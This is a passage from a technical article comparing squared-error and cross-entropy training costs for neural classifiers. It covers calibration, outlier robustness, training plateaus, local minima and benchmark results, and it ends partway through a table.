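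Neither cost guarantees the smallest mean absolute gap between outputs and posterior probabilities. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest mean absolute gap that any model in the family achieves. No individual gap exceeds 1, so the model that achieves $\varepsilon$ has a mean squared gap of at most $\varepsilon$. The model with the lowest squared error has a mean squared gap no larger than that, so its mean absolute gap is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the guarantee is only 0.1. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) shows that the guarantee for cross-entropy also scales with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, even when all outputs stay away from 0 and 1, and that in general neither cost can achieve a guarantee proportional to $\varepsilon$. When the family contains the posterior, cross-entropy can have an advantage, because its error bounds can improve when the lowest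 achievable cost is small.

### Outliers and wrong labels

Suppose a network gives an ill patient a 0.9999 probability of illness, but a clerk has recorded the patient as healthy. The cross-entropy for this example is 9.2, about 13 times its value at an output of 0.5. The squared error is almost exactly 1, which is its maximum and about four times its value at 0.5.

Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, showed how this can affect logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. They proved that two badly placed examples per input variable can bring the fitted weights arbitrarily close to zero. These examples have extreme inputs and lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

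The proof starts with all weights and the constant at zero, where every example has a cross-entropy of $\log 2$, so the total is fixed. With larger weights, the cross-entropy of a misclassified example grows roughly in proportion to its distance from the boundary. If the example is far enough away, its cross-entropy alone exceeds the total for the whole data set at zero weights, so the minimum must lie at smaller weights. The argument fails for squared error because a single example can never add more than 1.

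Croux and colleagues tried this on 39 measurements of whether blood vessels in the fingers narrowed after a breath. The fitted weights were 5.2 and 4.6. When they added one example and moved it further and further out on the wrong side, both weights shrank towards zero and the share of correct classifications fell close to 50%. Adding an example equally far out on the correct side changed almost nothing. Victoria-Feser also warns in *Robust Inference with Binary Data* (2002) that maximum likelihood can mislead when labels are wrong or inputs are extreme.

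Squared error through a sigmoid is much less sensitive to outliers than cross-entropy. In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2011) simulated data with one relevant input and added first five and then ten outliers. The curve fitted with cross-entropy became flatter each time, while the one fitted with squared error hardly moved. They then added 999 irrelevant inputs and a penalty that sets weak weights to zero. With outliers present, the relevant input soon became hard to distinguish from the irrelevant ones under cross-entropy, but it still stood out under squared error. Chi and Scott attribute the robustness to the factor $q(1-q)$, which is close to zero at extreme inputs because the outputs there are close to 0 or 1. However, when the model is correct and the data are clean, maximum likelihood gives more precise estimates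 from the same number of examples.

This robustness depends on the network having limited flexibility. If 5% of all labels are flipped at random, the recorded label is 1 with probability $0.05+0.9p$. A fully flexible network trained on unlimited data would learn that probability under either cost.

### A worked example with two inputs

The earlier model $q=\sigma(wx)$ has one weight and no constant term. In 90% of cases the input is $x=1$, and class 1 has a probability of 0.9. In the other 10% the input is $x=-10$, and class 1 is certain. Class 1 is more likely at both inputs, so the Bayes classifier always picks it and is wrong 9% of the time.

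The model can't do this, because $wx$ has opposite signs at the two inputs. If $w$ is positive, the model predicts class 1 at the common input and class 0 at the rare one, and its error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 19%. If $w$ is negative, the predictions are reversed and the error rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

The slope of the average cross-entropy is

$$0.9\,\big(\sigma(w)-0.9\big)+\sigma(10w).$$

Both terms increase with $w$, so the slope is zero only at $w\approx-0.052$. This negative weight therefore minimises cross-entropy and gives an error rate of 81%.

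For squared error, the mean squared distance from the posterior is

$$0.9\,\big(\sigma(w)-0.9\big)^2+0.1\,\sigma(10w)^2 .$$

This has two minima. The global minimum is at $w\approx2.2$, where the output at the common input is exactly right. The other is at $w\approx-0.045$, very close to the cross-entropy solution.

| Solution | Output at $x=1$ | Output at $x=-10$ | Mean squared distance | Mean KL divergence | Error rate |
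|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy minimum, $w=-0.052$ | 0.487 | 0.628 | 0.167 | 0.397 | 81% |
| Squared error, local minimum, $w=-0.045$ | 0.489 | 0.611 | 0.167 | 0.397 | 81% |
| Squared error, global minimum, $w=2.197$ | 0.900 | 0.0000000003 | 0.100 | 2.197 | 19% |
| True posterior | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 9% |

At $w=2.2$ the logit for the rare input is −22, so each rare example has a cross-entropy of about 22. These examples make up a tenth of the data, so they add 2.2 to the average, far more than getting the common examples right takes off it. Under squared error, being completely wrong about the rare group adds at most 0.1.

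The distance of the rare input matters as much as the choice of cost. If we move it from −10 to −1, both costs have their only minimum at $w=1.45$, with an error rate of 19%. The cross-entropy solution becomes negative only when the rare input is below −7.2. Adding a constant term to the logit would also remove the problem, because the model could then come as close to the posterior as we like, and both costs would lead to the Bayes error rate of 9%.

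Squared error has the better global minimum here, but gradient descent may not find it. At $w=0$ both outputs are 0.5, so the factor $q(1-q)$ is the same at both inputs and the two costs have slopes of the same sign, 0.14 for cross-entropy and 0.07 for squared error. Small downhill steps from there make $w$ negative under either cost, and under squared error they end at the local minimum. Only a starting weight above about 0.23 leads to the global one. Squared error can have local minima because, unlike cross-entropy, it is not convex in the weights of a sigmoid model.

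The example favours squared error only if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose class 1 is an illness, and missing a case has a loss of 0.9 while treating a healthy person has a loss of 0.1. We should then treat anyone whose probability of illness is above 0.1. Both outputs of the cross-entropy solution are above that threshold, so everyone is treated, as they would be using the true posterior. The average loss is 0.009. The global squared-error solution has a lower error rate, but it leaves the entire rare group untreated, and its average loss is 0.099, eleven times as high.

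A different choice of probabilities favours cross-entropy more directly. If half the inputs are $x=1$ with $p=0.5$ and half are $x=10$ with $p=0.01$, no single weight fits both probabilities. The best weight is −0.391 for cross-entropy and −0.297 for squared error.

| | Output where $p=0.5$ | Output where $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.403 | 0.020 |
| Squared error | 0.426 | 0.049 |

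The two solutions make the same decisions at a threshold of one half, so they have the same error rate. But squared error overstates the rare risk by a factor of five, compared with two for cross-entropy, though its estimate for the uncertain group is slightly better. If a follow-up test were worthwhile only above a 3% risk, using the squared-error model would mean testing half the population unnecessarily.

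Battisti, Burrascano and Pirollo (1997), in *Efficient Minimisation of the KL Distance*, addressed this weakness in networks with hidden layers. They note that least-squares training gives poor results where the quantity to be learned is small, which is a problem if the application needs accurate probabilities over a wide range. They derived an algorithm that minimises a KL-based cost with little computation, and report that it was effective in experiments on estimating posteriors for several classes.

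### Limited models on other data

Buja and colleagues recreate an example by Hand and Vinciotti in which the posterior rises around the corner of a square like a spiral staircase. The ideal decision boundary for every threshold is a straight line, but the lines for different thresholds are not parallel. A logistic model with two inputs always has parallel boundaries, so it can match only one of these lines at a time. When the model was fitted to 4,000 simulated points with cross-entropy, its boundary for a threshold of 0.3 was essentially parallel to the ideal boundary for 0.5. A proper cost with its weight $\omega$ concentrated around 0.3 recovered the ideal boundary for 0.3.

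They found a weaker version of this effect in real diabetes data from 724 patients. They fitted logistic regression to 200 random training sets, and fitted the same linear model to 200 others with a cost that gives more weight to high probabilities. The special cost led to better decisions at a threshold of 0.95. The improvement was borderline at 0.9, and at 0.5 the special cost did marginally worse than cross-entropy. The best cost for a limited model therefore depends on which decisions matter, and it may be neither squared error nor cross-entropy.

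Squared error can also lead to avoidable mistakes at a threshold of one half. Silva, Marques de Sá and Alexandre (2010), in *The MEE Principle in Data Classification*, built a problem in which a straight line through the origin must separate two classes. Half of each class lies in a narrow strip on its own side, and the other half is spread along a tail that reaches far into the other side. The best line has an error rate of 32.1%, but training with squared error produced one with 35.5%. With a longer tail, training with cross-entropy also missed the best line, giving an error rate of 41.1% when 36.2% was possible. Silva and colleagues designed the problem to show the advantage of a third cost that they advocate, the entropy of the errors, and training with it did produce the best line.

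*Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) compared cost functions on synthetic data, using a linear model. When the model could represent the true probabilities, cross-entropy gave the best average result on a worst-case measure of decision quality. When it could not, a cost designed for uncertain thresholds led to better decisions than cross-entropy, but to higher cross-entropy on test data. The experiment covered only two data-generating processes and did not establish a general advantage over squared error.

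## Why does gradient descent stall more easily under squared error?

The factor $q(1-q)$ makes squared error less sensitive to wrong labels, but it also slows training. A confident mistake may come from a wrong label or from an example the network hasn't learned yet, and squared error gives it little weight in both cases.

### The slope at the logit

The slope of the cost with respect to a weight is the slope of the cost with respect to the logit $z$, multiplied by the slope of $z$ with respect to the weight. The second factor is the same for every cost, so we can compare costs by their slopes with respect to $z$.

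With a sigmoid output, $q$ changes with $z$ at the rate $q(1-q)$. The slope with respect to $q$ is $q-t$ for half the squared error and $(q-t)/(q(1-q))$ for cross-entropy. Multiplying both by $q(1-q)$ gives

$$\text{cross-entropy:}\;\; \frac{\partial C}{\partial z} = q-t, \qquad \text{half the squared error:}\;\; \frac{\partial C}{\partial z} = (q-t)\,q(1-q).$$

Solla and colleagues pointed out in 1988 that the factor cancels in cross-entropy. For a target of 1, both slopes are negative, so gradient descent raises the logit. The sizes of the slopes are as follows.

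| Output | Cross-entropy | Half the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.081 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.148 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Under squared error with a target of 1, the slope is steepest at an output of one third and shrinks on either side. It is about as small at 0.01, where the output is almost completely wrong, as at 0.9, where the output is nearly right.

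With softmax, changing one logit changes every output. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to $z_j$ is still $q_j-t_j$, while for half the squared error it is

$$q_j\Big[(q_j-t_j)-\sum_k q_k\,(q_k-t_k)\Big].$$

The factor $q_j$ in front makes the slope tiny for any class with an output near zero, even if that class is the correct one. For example, when a classifier confidently outputs (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and the target is (1, 0, 0), the slopes are (−0.99, 0.98, 0.01) for cross-entropy and (−0.019, 0.029, −0.009) for half the squared error. The correct logit therefore rises about 51 times more slowly under squared error. The third slope is also negative under squared error, so gradient descent raises the logit of the third class, which is wrong too. This happens because splitting probability among the wrong classes lowers the cost.

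### A single unit that starts out wrong

To see how much time this costs, take one sigmoid unit with a target of 1 and a starting output of 0.01, and let gradient descent act on its logit directly. If we make the steps smaller and smaller, the logit moves continuously, at a speed equal to minus the slope. Writing $\tau$ for time, we get

$$\text{cross-entropy:}\;\; \frac{dz}{d\tau}=1-q, \qquad \text{half the squared error:}\;\; \frac{dz}{d\tau}=q(1-q)^2 .$$

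Substituting $q=e^z/(1+e^z)$ and integrating gives the time between any two logits exactly:

$$\tau = \Big[\,z+e^{z}\,\Big]_{\text{start}}^{\text{end}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau = \Big[\,3z-e^{-z}+3e^{z}+\tfrac12e^{2z}\,\Big]_{\text{start}}^{\text{end}} .$$

An output of 0.01 corresponds to $z=-4.595$ and an output of 0.5 to $z=0$. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes a time of $1+4.585\approx5.6$ under cross-entropy and $2.5+112.8\approx115$ under squared error.

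| Output reached, starting from 0.01 | Time, cross-entropy | Time, half the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.7 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 115 |
| 0.9 | 15.8 | 187 |
| 0.99 | 108 | 5,324 |

Nearly half of the 115 time units pass before the output reaches 0.02. This is a plateau, a stretch in which the cost hardly falls although the output is far from its target. Its length comes from the term $e^{-z}$, which is roughly one divided by the starting output. Under cross-entropy, the delay grows only with the logarithm of that number. A unit that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.5 after 7.9 time units under cross-entropy and 1,022 under squared error.

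The final approach is slow for a different reason. Let $e=1-q$ be the remaining error. Once it is small, its speed is about $-e^2$ under cross-entropy and $-e^3$ under squared error, and so

$$e\approx\frac1\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad e\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\tau}} .$$

Reducing the remaining error tenfold takes ten times as long under cross-entropy and a hundred times as long under squared error. Both costs still fall in proportion to $1/\tau$, since half the squared error is $e^2/2\approx1/(4\tau)$, so a plot of the training cost would not show this difference.

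These late rates apply when the label is certain, because the ideal logit is infinite. If the posterior $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the ideal logit is finite and gradient descent approaches it exponentially under both costs, at the rate $p(1-p)$ for cross-entropy and $p^2(1-p)^2$ for half the squared error. Cross-entropy is 4 times as fast at $p=0.5$, 11 times at 0.9 and 101 times at 0.99. The disadvantage of squared error is therefore mild where classes overlap heavily, but it becomes severe as the label approaches certainty.

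### Many classes

A softmax network with $K$ classes and zero initial weights assigns each class probability $1/K$. If $K$ is large, every example starts on the plateau, even though the network has not yet made a confident mistake. In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed training from this starting point in a model with a single softmax layer. In the simplest version of the model, all examples of a class have the same input, and the inputs of different classes are orthogonal. Class $i$ makes up a share $\pi_i$ of the data, and training is continuous gradient descent on the population risk.

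Each class then develops independently of the others. If $q_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$ at that class's own input, its speed is

$$\text{cross-entropy:}\;\; \frac{K}{K-1}\,\pi_i\,q_i(1-q_i)^2, \qquad \text{half the squared error:}\;\; \Big(\frac{K}{K-1}\Big)^2\pi_i\,q_i^2(1-q_i)^3 .$$

These speeds match those of the single unit's output, apart from the factors in front. Because the speed is proportional to $\pi_i$, the network learns the more frequent classes first. Class $i$ reaches a fixed probability such as 0.5 in a time of order $(\log K)/\pi_i$ under cross-entropy and $K/\pi_i$ under squared error. With 1,000 classes, the exact formulas give about $7.9/\pi_i$ and $1{,}020/\pi_i$, so a class that makes up 1% of the data takes about 790 time units under cross-entropy and 102,000 under squared error.

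Tsiolis and colleagues then assume that class frequencies follow a power law, $\pi_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$. The many separate learning curves add up to one smooth curve. Under cross-entropy, the population risk stays near $\log K$ until the network has learned the most frequent class, then falls roughly as $\tau^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$, and finally as $K/\tau$ once the network has made substantial progress on every class. To compare the losses fairly, they also use cross-entropy to evaluate the model trained with squared error. Its first two phases last about $K$ times as long, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its risk finally falls as $1/\sqrt{\tau}$.

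The squared-error results cover only noiseless inputs. For cross-entropy, the same pattern holds with noisy inputs up to a time inversely proportional to the noise level. The experiment on real images used only cross-entropy. Tsiolis and colleagues took fixed features of ImageNet photographs from a pre-trained network, resampled the 1,000 classes to follow a power law, and trained a softmax layer on them for 500,000 steps. As predicted, more frequent classes reached an average probability of 0.1 earlier. The times grew as $(\log K)/\pi_i$ raised to a power of 1.16 to 1.18 rather than the predicted 1, so rare classes took somewhat longer than expected. The $K$-fold delay under squared error is proved for an idealised model but has no matching experiment.

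### The early dispute over speed

In 1988, Solla and colleagues compared the two costs on a small task called the contiguity problem. They trained a network on 100 strings of ten zeros and ones to classify whether the ones formed two blocks, as in 0110011100, or three. The network had ten hidden units, each connected to the same number of neighbouring inputs, which they varied from two to six. For each number, they ran both costs from the same ten random starting points. The table gives the average number of passes through the training set in the successful runs.

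| Inputs per hidden unit | Squared error | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 339 | 84 |
| 3 | 1,995 | 593 |
| 4 | 2,077 | 269 |
| 5 | 2,161 | 225 |
| 6 | 2,147 | 189 |

Faster training did not improve accuracy on new strings. Accuracy was the same or nearly the same at three of the five widths, and higher under squared error at the other two (95% against 91%, and 90% against 81%). Solla and colleagues attributed the faster training to relative entropy's steeper cost surface. They estimated that its average slope was about one and a half times that of squared error, and showed that it also rises more steeply around a correct output.

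In *A Comparison between Squared Error and Relative Entropy Metrics*, Watrous (1992) objected that one cost surface could be steeper than the other merely because of its scale. If one cost were exactly five times the other, dividing its step size by five would produce identical training. Watrous matched the two costs at an output of 0.5, which requires dividing relative entropy by $8\ln2\approx5.5$. The best step sizes on the contiguity problem differed by almost the same factor, 1.0 for squared error and 0.2 for relative entropy. Solla and colleagues had used 0.25 and 0.125, which are a quarter of the best step size for squared error and more than half of the best step size for relative entropy.

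Watrous repeated the comparison with those original step sizes, running each cost function 50 times for up to 2,000 passes. Squared error led to a perfect score on the training strings in 8 runs, and relative entropy did so in 16. When Watrous reduced the step size for relative entropy to offset its larger scale, only 10 runs reached a perfect score. None of the runs met the stopping criterion, although Solla and colleagues had reported success from every starting point at widths of three or more.

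Watrous then switched to a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the cost function's curvature and searches for the best step length at every iteration. Relative entropy no longer sped up learning. Average accuracy on the training strings was higher under squared error at all five widths, by between 1 and 14 percentage points. However, 4 of the 100 runs with relative entropy reached the stopping criterion, all within 60 iterations, and no runs with squared error did. Watrous concluded that relative entropy might slightly raise the chance of a good solution, and suggested that the differences had more to do with its larger penalty for extreme outliers than with steepness.

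The step size explains part of the gap, but a fixed step size can't cancel the factor $q(1-q)$, because that factor changes during training. For the single unit above, quadrupling the step size under squared error makes the two slopes equal at an output of 0.5. The time from 0.01 to 0.5 falls from 115 to 29, which is still about five times as long as under cross-entropy. A quasi-Newton method can lengthen its steps where the surface is flat, so it is not surprising that cross-entropy's advantage disappeared with that method.

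The stopping criterion may also have widened the gap in 1988. Training continued until the network classified all new strings correctly or the squared errors on the 100 training strings summed to at most 0.01, a typical error of 0.01 per string. The single unit takes about 50 times as long to get that close to its target with squared error as with Kullback-Leibler divergence. Someone who needed only correct decisions could have stopped much earlier.

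Later tests on other data also favoured cross-entropy. Zhou and Austin (1998), in *Learning criteria for training neural network classifiers*, report that on several benchmarks, networks trained faster with cross-entropy than with squared error and generalised equally well or better.

### Stalling in a speech recogniser

Golik, Doetsch and Ney (2013), in *Cross-entropy vs. squared error training*, compared the costs on much larger tasks, with softmax outputs in both cases. Their speech network, trained on 50 hours of English, had a hidden layer of 2,000 units and 4,500 output classes, each standing for a piece of a speech sound. Their handwriting network had 79 output classes and was recurrent, meaning it processed a line of text step by step. Each network was part of a larger system that also used a language model. The table gives the word error rate, roughly the share of words the whole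 system got wrong on the evaluation data.

| Training | Speech | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy from a random start | 30.9% | 22.7% |
| Squared error from a random start | 47.4% | 24.4% |
| Cross-entropy, then squared error | 30.5% | 21.9% |

Watrous's objection about step sizes is weaker here, because Golik and colleagues searched over learning rates, ranges of initial weights and stopping conditions to find the best possible squared-error system for speech. For handwriting, they gave the squared-error network a learning rate ten times as high as the cross-entropy network's, but it still needed 25 passes through the data, compared with 5 for cross-entropy. They also plotted the slopes at the output layer on part of the training data, and many misclassified examples had slopes close to zero under squared error.

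The gap between the two cost functions was much wider for speech, with 4,500 classes, than for handwriting, with 79. We would expect this from Tsiolis and colleagues' analysis, in which the plateau gets longer as the number of classes grows. But the two networks also differed in design, size and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The bottom row of the table shows the results of switching to squared error after training with cross-entropy. Golik and colleagues first confirmed that more training with cross-entropy did not help, then continued with squared error. The speech network converged after three more passes, and both systems improved. Good solutions under squared error therefore existed, but gradient descent did not reach them from a random start. The improvement may come from the same robustness that causes the stalling. Once a network gets most examples right, the examples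 it still gets confidently wrong are more likely to be mislabelled or untypical, so it helps to give them little weight. An improvement of 0.4 percentage points in one speech network is weak evidence for this, though the handwriting system also improved.

### Convexity and local minima

A plateau delays gradient descent, but a local minimum that isn't global can stop it permanently. Cross-entropy has no such minima in a network without hidden units. Each logit in that network is a weighted sum of the inputs, so cross-entropy is convex in the weights as well as in the logits.

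We can check this for a sigmoid by differentiating the slopes once more. The curvature of cross-entropy along the logit is $q(1-q)$, which is always positive. For half the squared error with a target of 1 it is

$$q(1-q)^2\,(3q-1),$$

which is negative when the output is below one third. The training cost is a sum of such curves, one for each example. A sum of convex curves is convex, but a sum of curves that bend both ways can have several dips, as in the earlier example with two inputs.

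Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, plot a case with one weight $w$ and two examples. One has input 10 and target 0.55, and the other has input 0.7 and target 0.25. Under squared error, the total cost has a good minimum of 0.064 near $w=0.01$ and a poor one of 0.30 near $w=-1.57$. The barrier between them is only about 0.32 high, but gradient descent with small steps from $w=-1$ ends at the poor minimum. Class labels give the same minima if 11 of 20 cases at the first input and 5 of 20 at the second belong to class 1. Under cross-entropy, the same data have a single minimum.

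Their general construction repeats this trick. Because squared error is bounded when the output comes from a sigmoid, the cost of an example is almost flat once its logit is far from zero. A new example with a much larger input creates a narrow dip close to $w=0$ and adds only a nearly constant amount at the older minima, which therefore survive. In this way $n$ examples can produce $n$ local minima for one weight. With $d$ weights, we can give each weight its own $n/d$ examples. Every combination of the separate minima is then a minimum of the whole cost, which makes

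$$\Big\lfloor \frac{n}{d} \Big\rfloor^{d}$$

minima, where the brackets mean rounding down. Ten examples and two weights give 25. Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data can produce exponentially many minima. They also proved that there are no bad minima if some setting of the weights fits every target exactly. A sigmoid can't do that for targets of 0 and 1, which it only approaches.

*Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1989) showed that squared error can have local minima even in a network without hidden units, contrary to what the paper calls "folk knowledge". Its counterexample uses 125 training examples with input values of 1 or −1, and a network with four weights, a threshold and outputs between −1 and 1. In the proof, 80 of the examples determine where a minimum lies. The other 45 are badly misclassified there, but their cost is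 so flat that they hardly shift the minimum. The total squared error at this minimum is about 199, while setting all weights to zero would give 125.

Brady, Raghavan and Slawny proved in *Gradient descent fails to separate* (1988) that minimising squared error can misclassify some examples even when the data are separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the inputs could separate the classes. Their 1989 paper, *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed*, gives datasets for which the cost has only one minimum and that minimum misclassifies some examples. It also gives a dataset of four two-dimensional inputs on which gradient descent falls into a local minimum from a large region of starting points. The perceptron, an older learning rule for a single unit, classifies all of these datasets correctly. Networks with hidden layers can also fail on separable data.

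Sontag and Sussmann note that a construction by Brady and colleagues depends on using targets such as 0.1 and 0.9 instead of the limits 0 and 1. With a target of 0.9, an output of 0.999 counts as an error even though the classification is correct. Many such easy examples can pull the weights back and outweigh a few difficult ones on the wrong side. Cross-entropy with the same targets would also penalise these outputs, so this failure is not an argument for cross-entropy. Sontag and Sussmann (1991), in *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do*, fix the problem by not penalising outputs that are beyond their targets. On separable data, continuous gradient descent then finds separating weights in finite time from any starting point. Bad local minima can remain if the data are not separable. Gori and Tesi (1992), in *On the problem of local minima in backpropagation*, also proved convergence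 for linearly separable classes, under conditions on the network and the training data.

All of these counterexamples are artificial, and Sontag and Sussmann acknowledge that real problems may not behave the same way. The counterexamples show that squared error through a sigmoid lacks the guarantee that cross-entropy has in a single layer, but they don't show how often gradient descent meets such minima in practice.

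### Linear outputs

The stalling comes from combining squared error with a sigmoid or softmax. If the output is the logit itself, so that $q=z$, the slope of half the squared error is $q-t$, without the factor $q(1-q)$. The cost is then also convex in the weights of a single layer.

Auer and colleagues explain both convex pairings with one formula. Let $\phi$ be any increasing, differentiable function that turns the logit into the output. Its "matching loss" is

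$$L(t,q)=\int_{\phi^{-1}(t)}^{\phi^{-1}(q)}\big(\phi(z)-t\big)\,dz .$$

The matching loss is defined to have slope $q-t$ with respect to the logit. Its curvature is $\phi'(z)$, which is never negative, so the loss is convex in the weights. For a sigmoid output, the matching loss is cross-entropy, and for a linear output it is half the squared error.

With a linear output, the single unit goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in 0.68 time units and reaches 0.99 after 4.6, compared with 108 for cross-entropy with a sigmoid. Its remaining error shrinks exponentially because the target is a finite logit. Tsiolis and colleagues find the same in their model with many classes, where each class takes a time of order $1/\pi_i$, with no factor of $\log K$ or $K$. So a finding that squared error trains slowly may not apply to networks with linear outputs, which the large modern comparisons use.

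However, linear outputs can be negative or greater than 1, so they are not probabilities, and we cannot always calculate their cross-entropy. Also, when the target is 1, outputs of 3 and −1 have the same squared error, although only −1 indicates the wrong class.

### Hidden layers

With hidden layers, neither cost is convex in the weights. The smallest example is a chain with two weights, $a$ and $b$, in which the input is 1, the target is 1 and the logit is $ab$. At both $a=b=2$ and $a=b=-2$, the output is 0.982, the cross-entropy is 0.018 and half the squared error is 0.0002. At the midpoint, $a=b=0$, the output is 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.693 and half the squared error is 0.125. A convex cost could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The cost is still not convex with a linear output, because $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ then both fit perfectly while their midpoint does not.

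Gradient descent also stalls at the midpoint under both costs. The slope with respect to $a$ is the slope with respect to the logit times $b$, and the slope with respect to $b$ is the slope with respect to the logit times $a$, so both are zero when $a=b=0$. From a nearby point with $a=b$, the weights grow exponentially at first, at a rate of 0.5 under cross-entropy and 0.125 under half the squared error, so leaving the flat region takes about four times as long under squared error.

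Cross-entropy cancels only the factor from the output layer. If the hidden units are also sigmoids, backpropagation multiplies the slope by $h(1-h)$ at each hidden unit it passes through, where $h$ is that unit's output. These factors are the same for both costs, so a network can stall in its hidden layers even when the slope at the output is large.

Gradient descent can also get trapped in local minima. In the contiguity experiments, Solla and colleagues found that this happened often when each hidden unit had only two inputs, though less often with relative entropy. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* proves that, for almost all practical data sets, networks with one hidden layer of ReLU-like units have infinitely many local minima. (A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged.) Gradient descent doesn't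 necessarily end up in one of them, and there are proofs that it reaches a global minimum of the training cost in very wide networks.

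## Which cost gives the more accurate classifier in practice?

Neither cost is reliably more accurate, and which one does better depends on the task. In most direct comparisons on modern networks, their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. Slow training under squared error need not reduce accuracy, because we can train for longer or remove the softmax that causes the stalling. Most of these comparisons date from 2020 to 2024, when cross-entropy was the standard cost, as it still is.

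### The largest comparison

Hui and Belkin compared the two costs on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020), with five random starts for each task. They took the networks and settings from earlier work, which had tuned them for cross-entropy. For squared error they removed the softmax, adjusted the learning rate and, on most tasks with 42 or more classes, rescaled the cost. Squared error did as well as or better than cross-entropy on 22 of the 28 tasks.

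| Network and task | Classes | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, do two sentences mean the same? (accuracy) | 2 | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| LSTM+CNN, same task (accuracy) | 2 | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Transformer-XL, characters in text8 (accuracy) | 27 | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Transformer-XL, characters in enwik8 (accuracy) | 204 | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| VGG+BLSTM, Librispeech audiobooks (word error) | 1,000 | 9.8% | 10.6% |
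| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs (accuracy) | 1,000 | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet photographs (accuracy) | 1,000 | 74.6% | 77.0% |

Their tables contain 27 results, leaving out top-5 accuracy, which counts a photograph as correctly classified when the right class is among the five largest outputs. Squared error does better in 17, ties in five and does worse in five. Fifteen of the 17 are in language and speech. In vision it does better in two of five, both by 0.1 points.

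Hui and Belkin also report that results varied less between random starts with squared error on 21 tasks. Their table shows a smaller standard deviation for squared error in 19 of 29 rows, which supports a slightly weaker claim.

Earlier comparisons on modern networks were much narrower. Janocha and Czarnecki used only handwritten digits and small photographs in *On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification* (2017). According to Hui and Belkin, Janocha and Czarnecki concluded that other costs are preferable to cross-entropy for some applications.

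### How firm are the wins?

Many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. We can estimate the standard error of each difference between two five-run averages from the reported standard deviations. About nine of the 17 wins and two of the five losses are more than twice that error. The two clear losses are EfficientNet on ImageNet and Transformer-XL on enwik8. Two of the clear wins, word error and character error on Librispeech, come from the same trained speech model.

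The squared-error models also trained for longer on some tasks. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 took 168,885 steps under squared error and 112,590 under cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin therefore repeated the comparison with the same number of passes through the data for both costs. Squared error was then equal or better in 20 of the 27 results. Its ResNet-50 accuracy fell to 76.0%, just below that of cross-entropy. Its word error rate on Librispeech rose to 10.3%, which was still better than the 10.6% under cross-entropy.

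EfficientNet's problem under squared error was a poor fit to the training data. Its training accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 81.4% under cross-entropy. ResNet-50 also fitted its training photographs less well under squared error (77.7% against 80.5%), but that didn't reduce its accuracy on new photographs.

The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) has a longer table, with 34 results. Six of these used datasets, subsets or networks that were not in the 2020 comparison, five of them in vision. Cross-entropy was better on all six, by between 0.1 and 1.9 points. For the Librispeech model above, the table gives word errors of 8.0% with squared error and 8.2% with cross-entropy, which reduces squared error's lead from 0.8 points to 0.2.

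The purpose of that paper was to propose a hybrid called squentropy. It adds the average squared logit of the wrong classes to the softmax cross-entropy:

$$-\log q_c+\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq c} z_j^2 ,$$

where $c$ is the correct class and $K$ the number of classes. The hybrid was best or tied for best in 24 of the 34 results, although Hui and colleagues mostly trained it with settings tuned for cross-entropy. On EfficientNet it reached 76.4%, which recovers 1.8 of the 2.4 points that squared error had lost. The hybrid still pushes the wrong logits towards zero, as squared error does, but uses cross-entropy for the correct class. Most of the trouble with EfficientNet may therefore come from the way squared error treats the correct class.

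### What the rescaled outputs estimate

Hui and Belkin removed softmax from the networks they trained with squared error because it appeared to impede optimisation, which fits the stalling described earlier. Their tables contain no networks that combine squared error with softmax, so their results don't separate the effect of the cost from that of the output layer.

For Librispeech and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes each, they also rescaled the cost. Apart from a constant factor, the rescaled cost of one example is

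$$k\,(z_c-M)^2+\sum_{j\neq c} z_j^2 ,$$

with $k=15$ and $M=30$. The target for the correct class is $M$ instead of 1, and an error on that class counts $k$ times as much as an error on any other.

We can find what these outputs estimate by the same method as before. At a fixed input, a class with posterior $p$ is the correct one with probability $p$, so its output $z$ has an average cost of

$$p\,k\,(z-M)^2+(1-p)\,z^2 .$$

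Setting the slope to zero gives $kp(z-M)+(1-p)z=0$, and therefore

$$z=\frac{kpM}{kp+1-p}.$$

When $k=1$, this is $M$ times the posterior for any $M$, so it equals the posterior when $M=1$. With the values of $k$ and $M$ used on ImageNet, it is neither the posterior nor $M$ times the posterior.

| Posterior | Best output with $k=15$, $M=30$ | Output divided by 30 |
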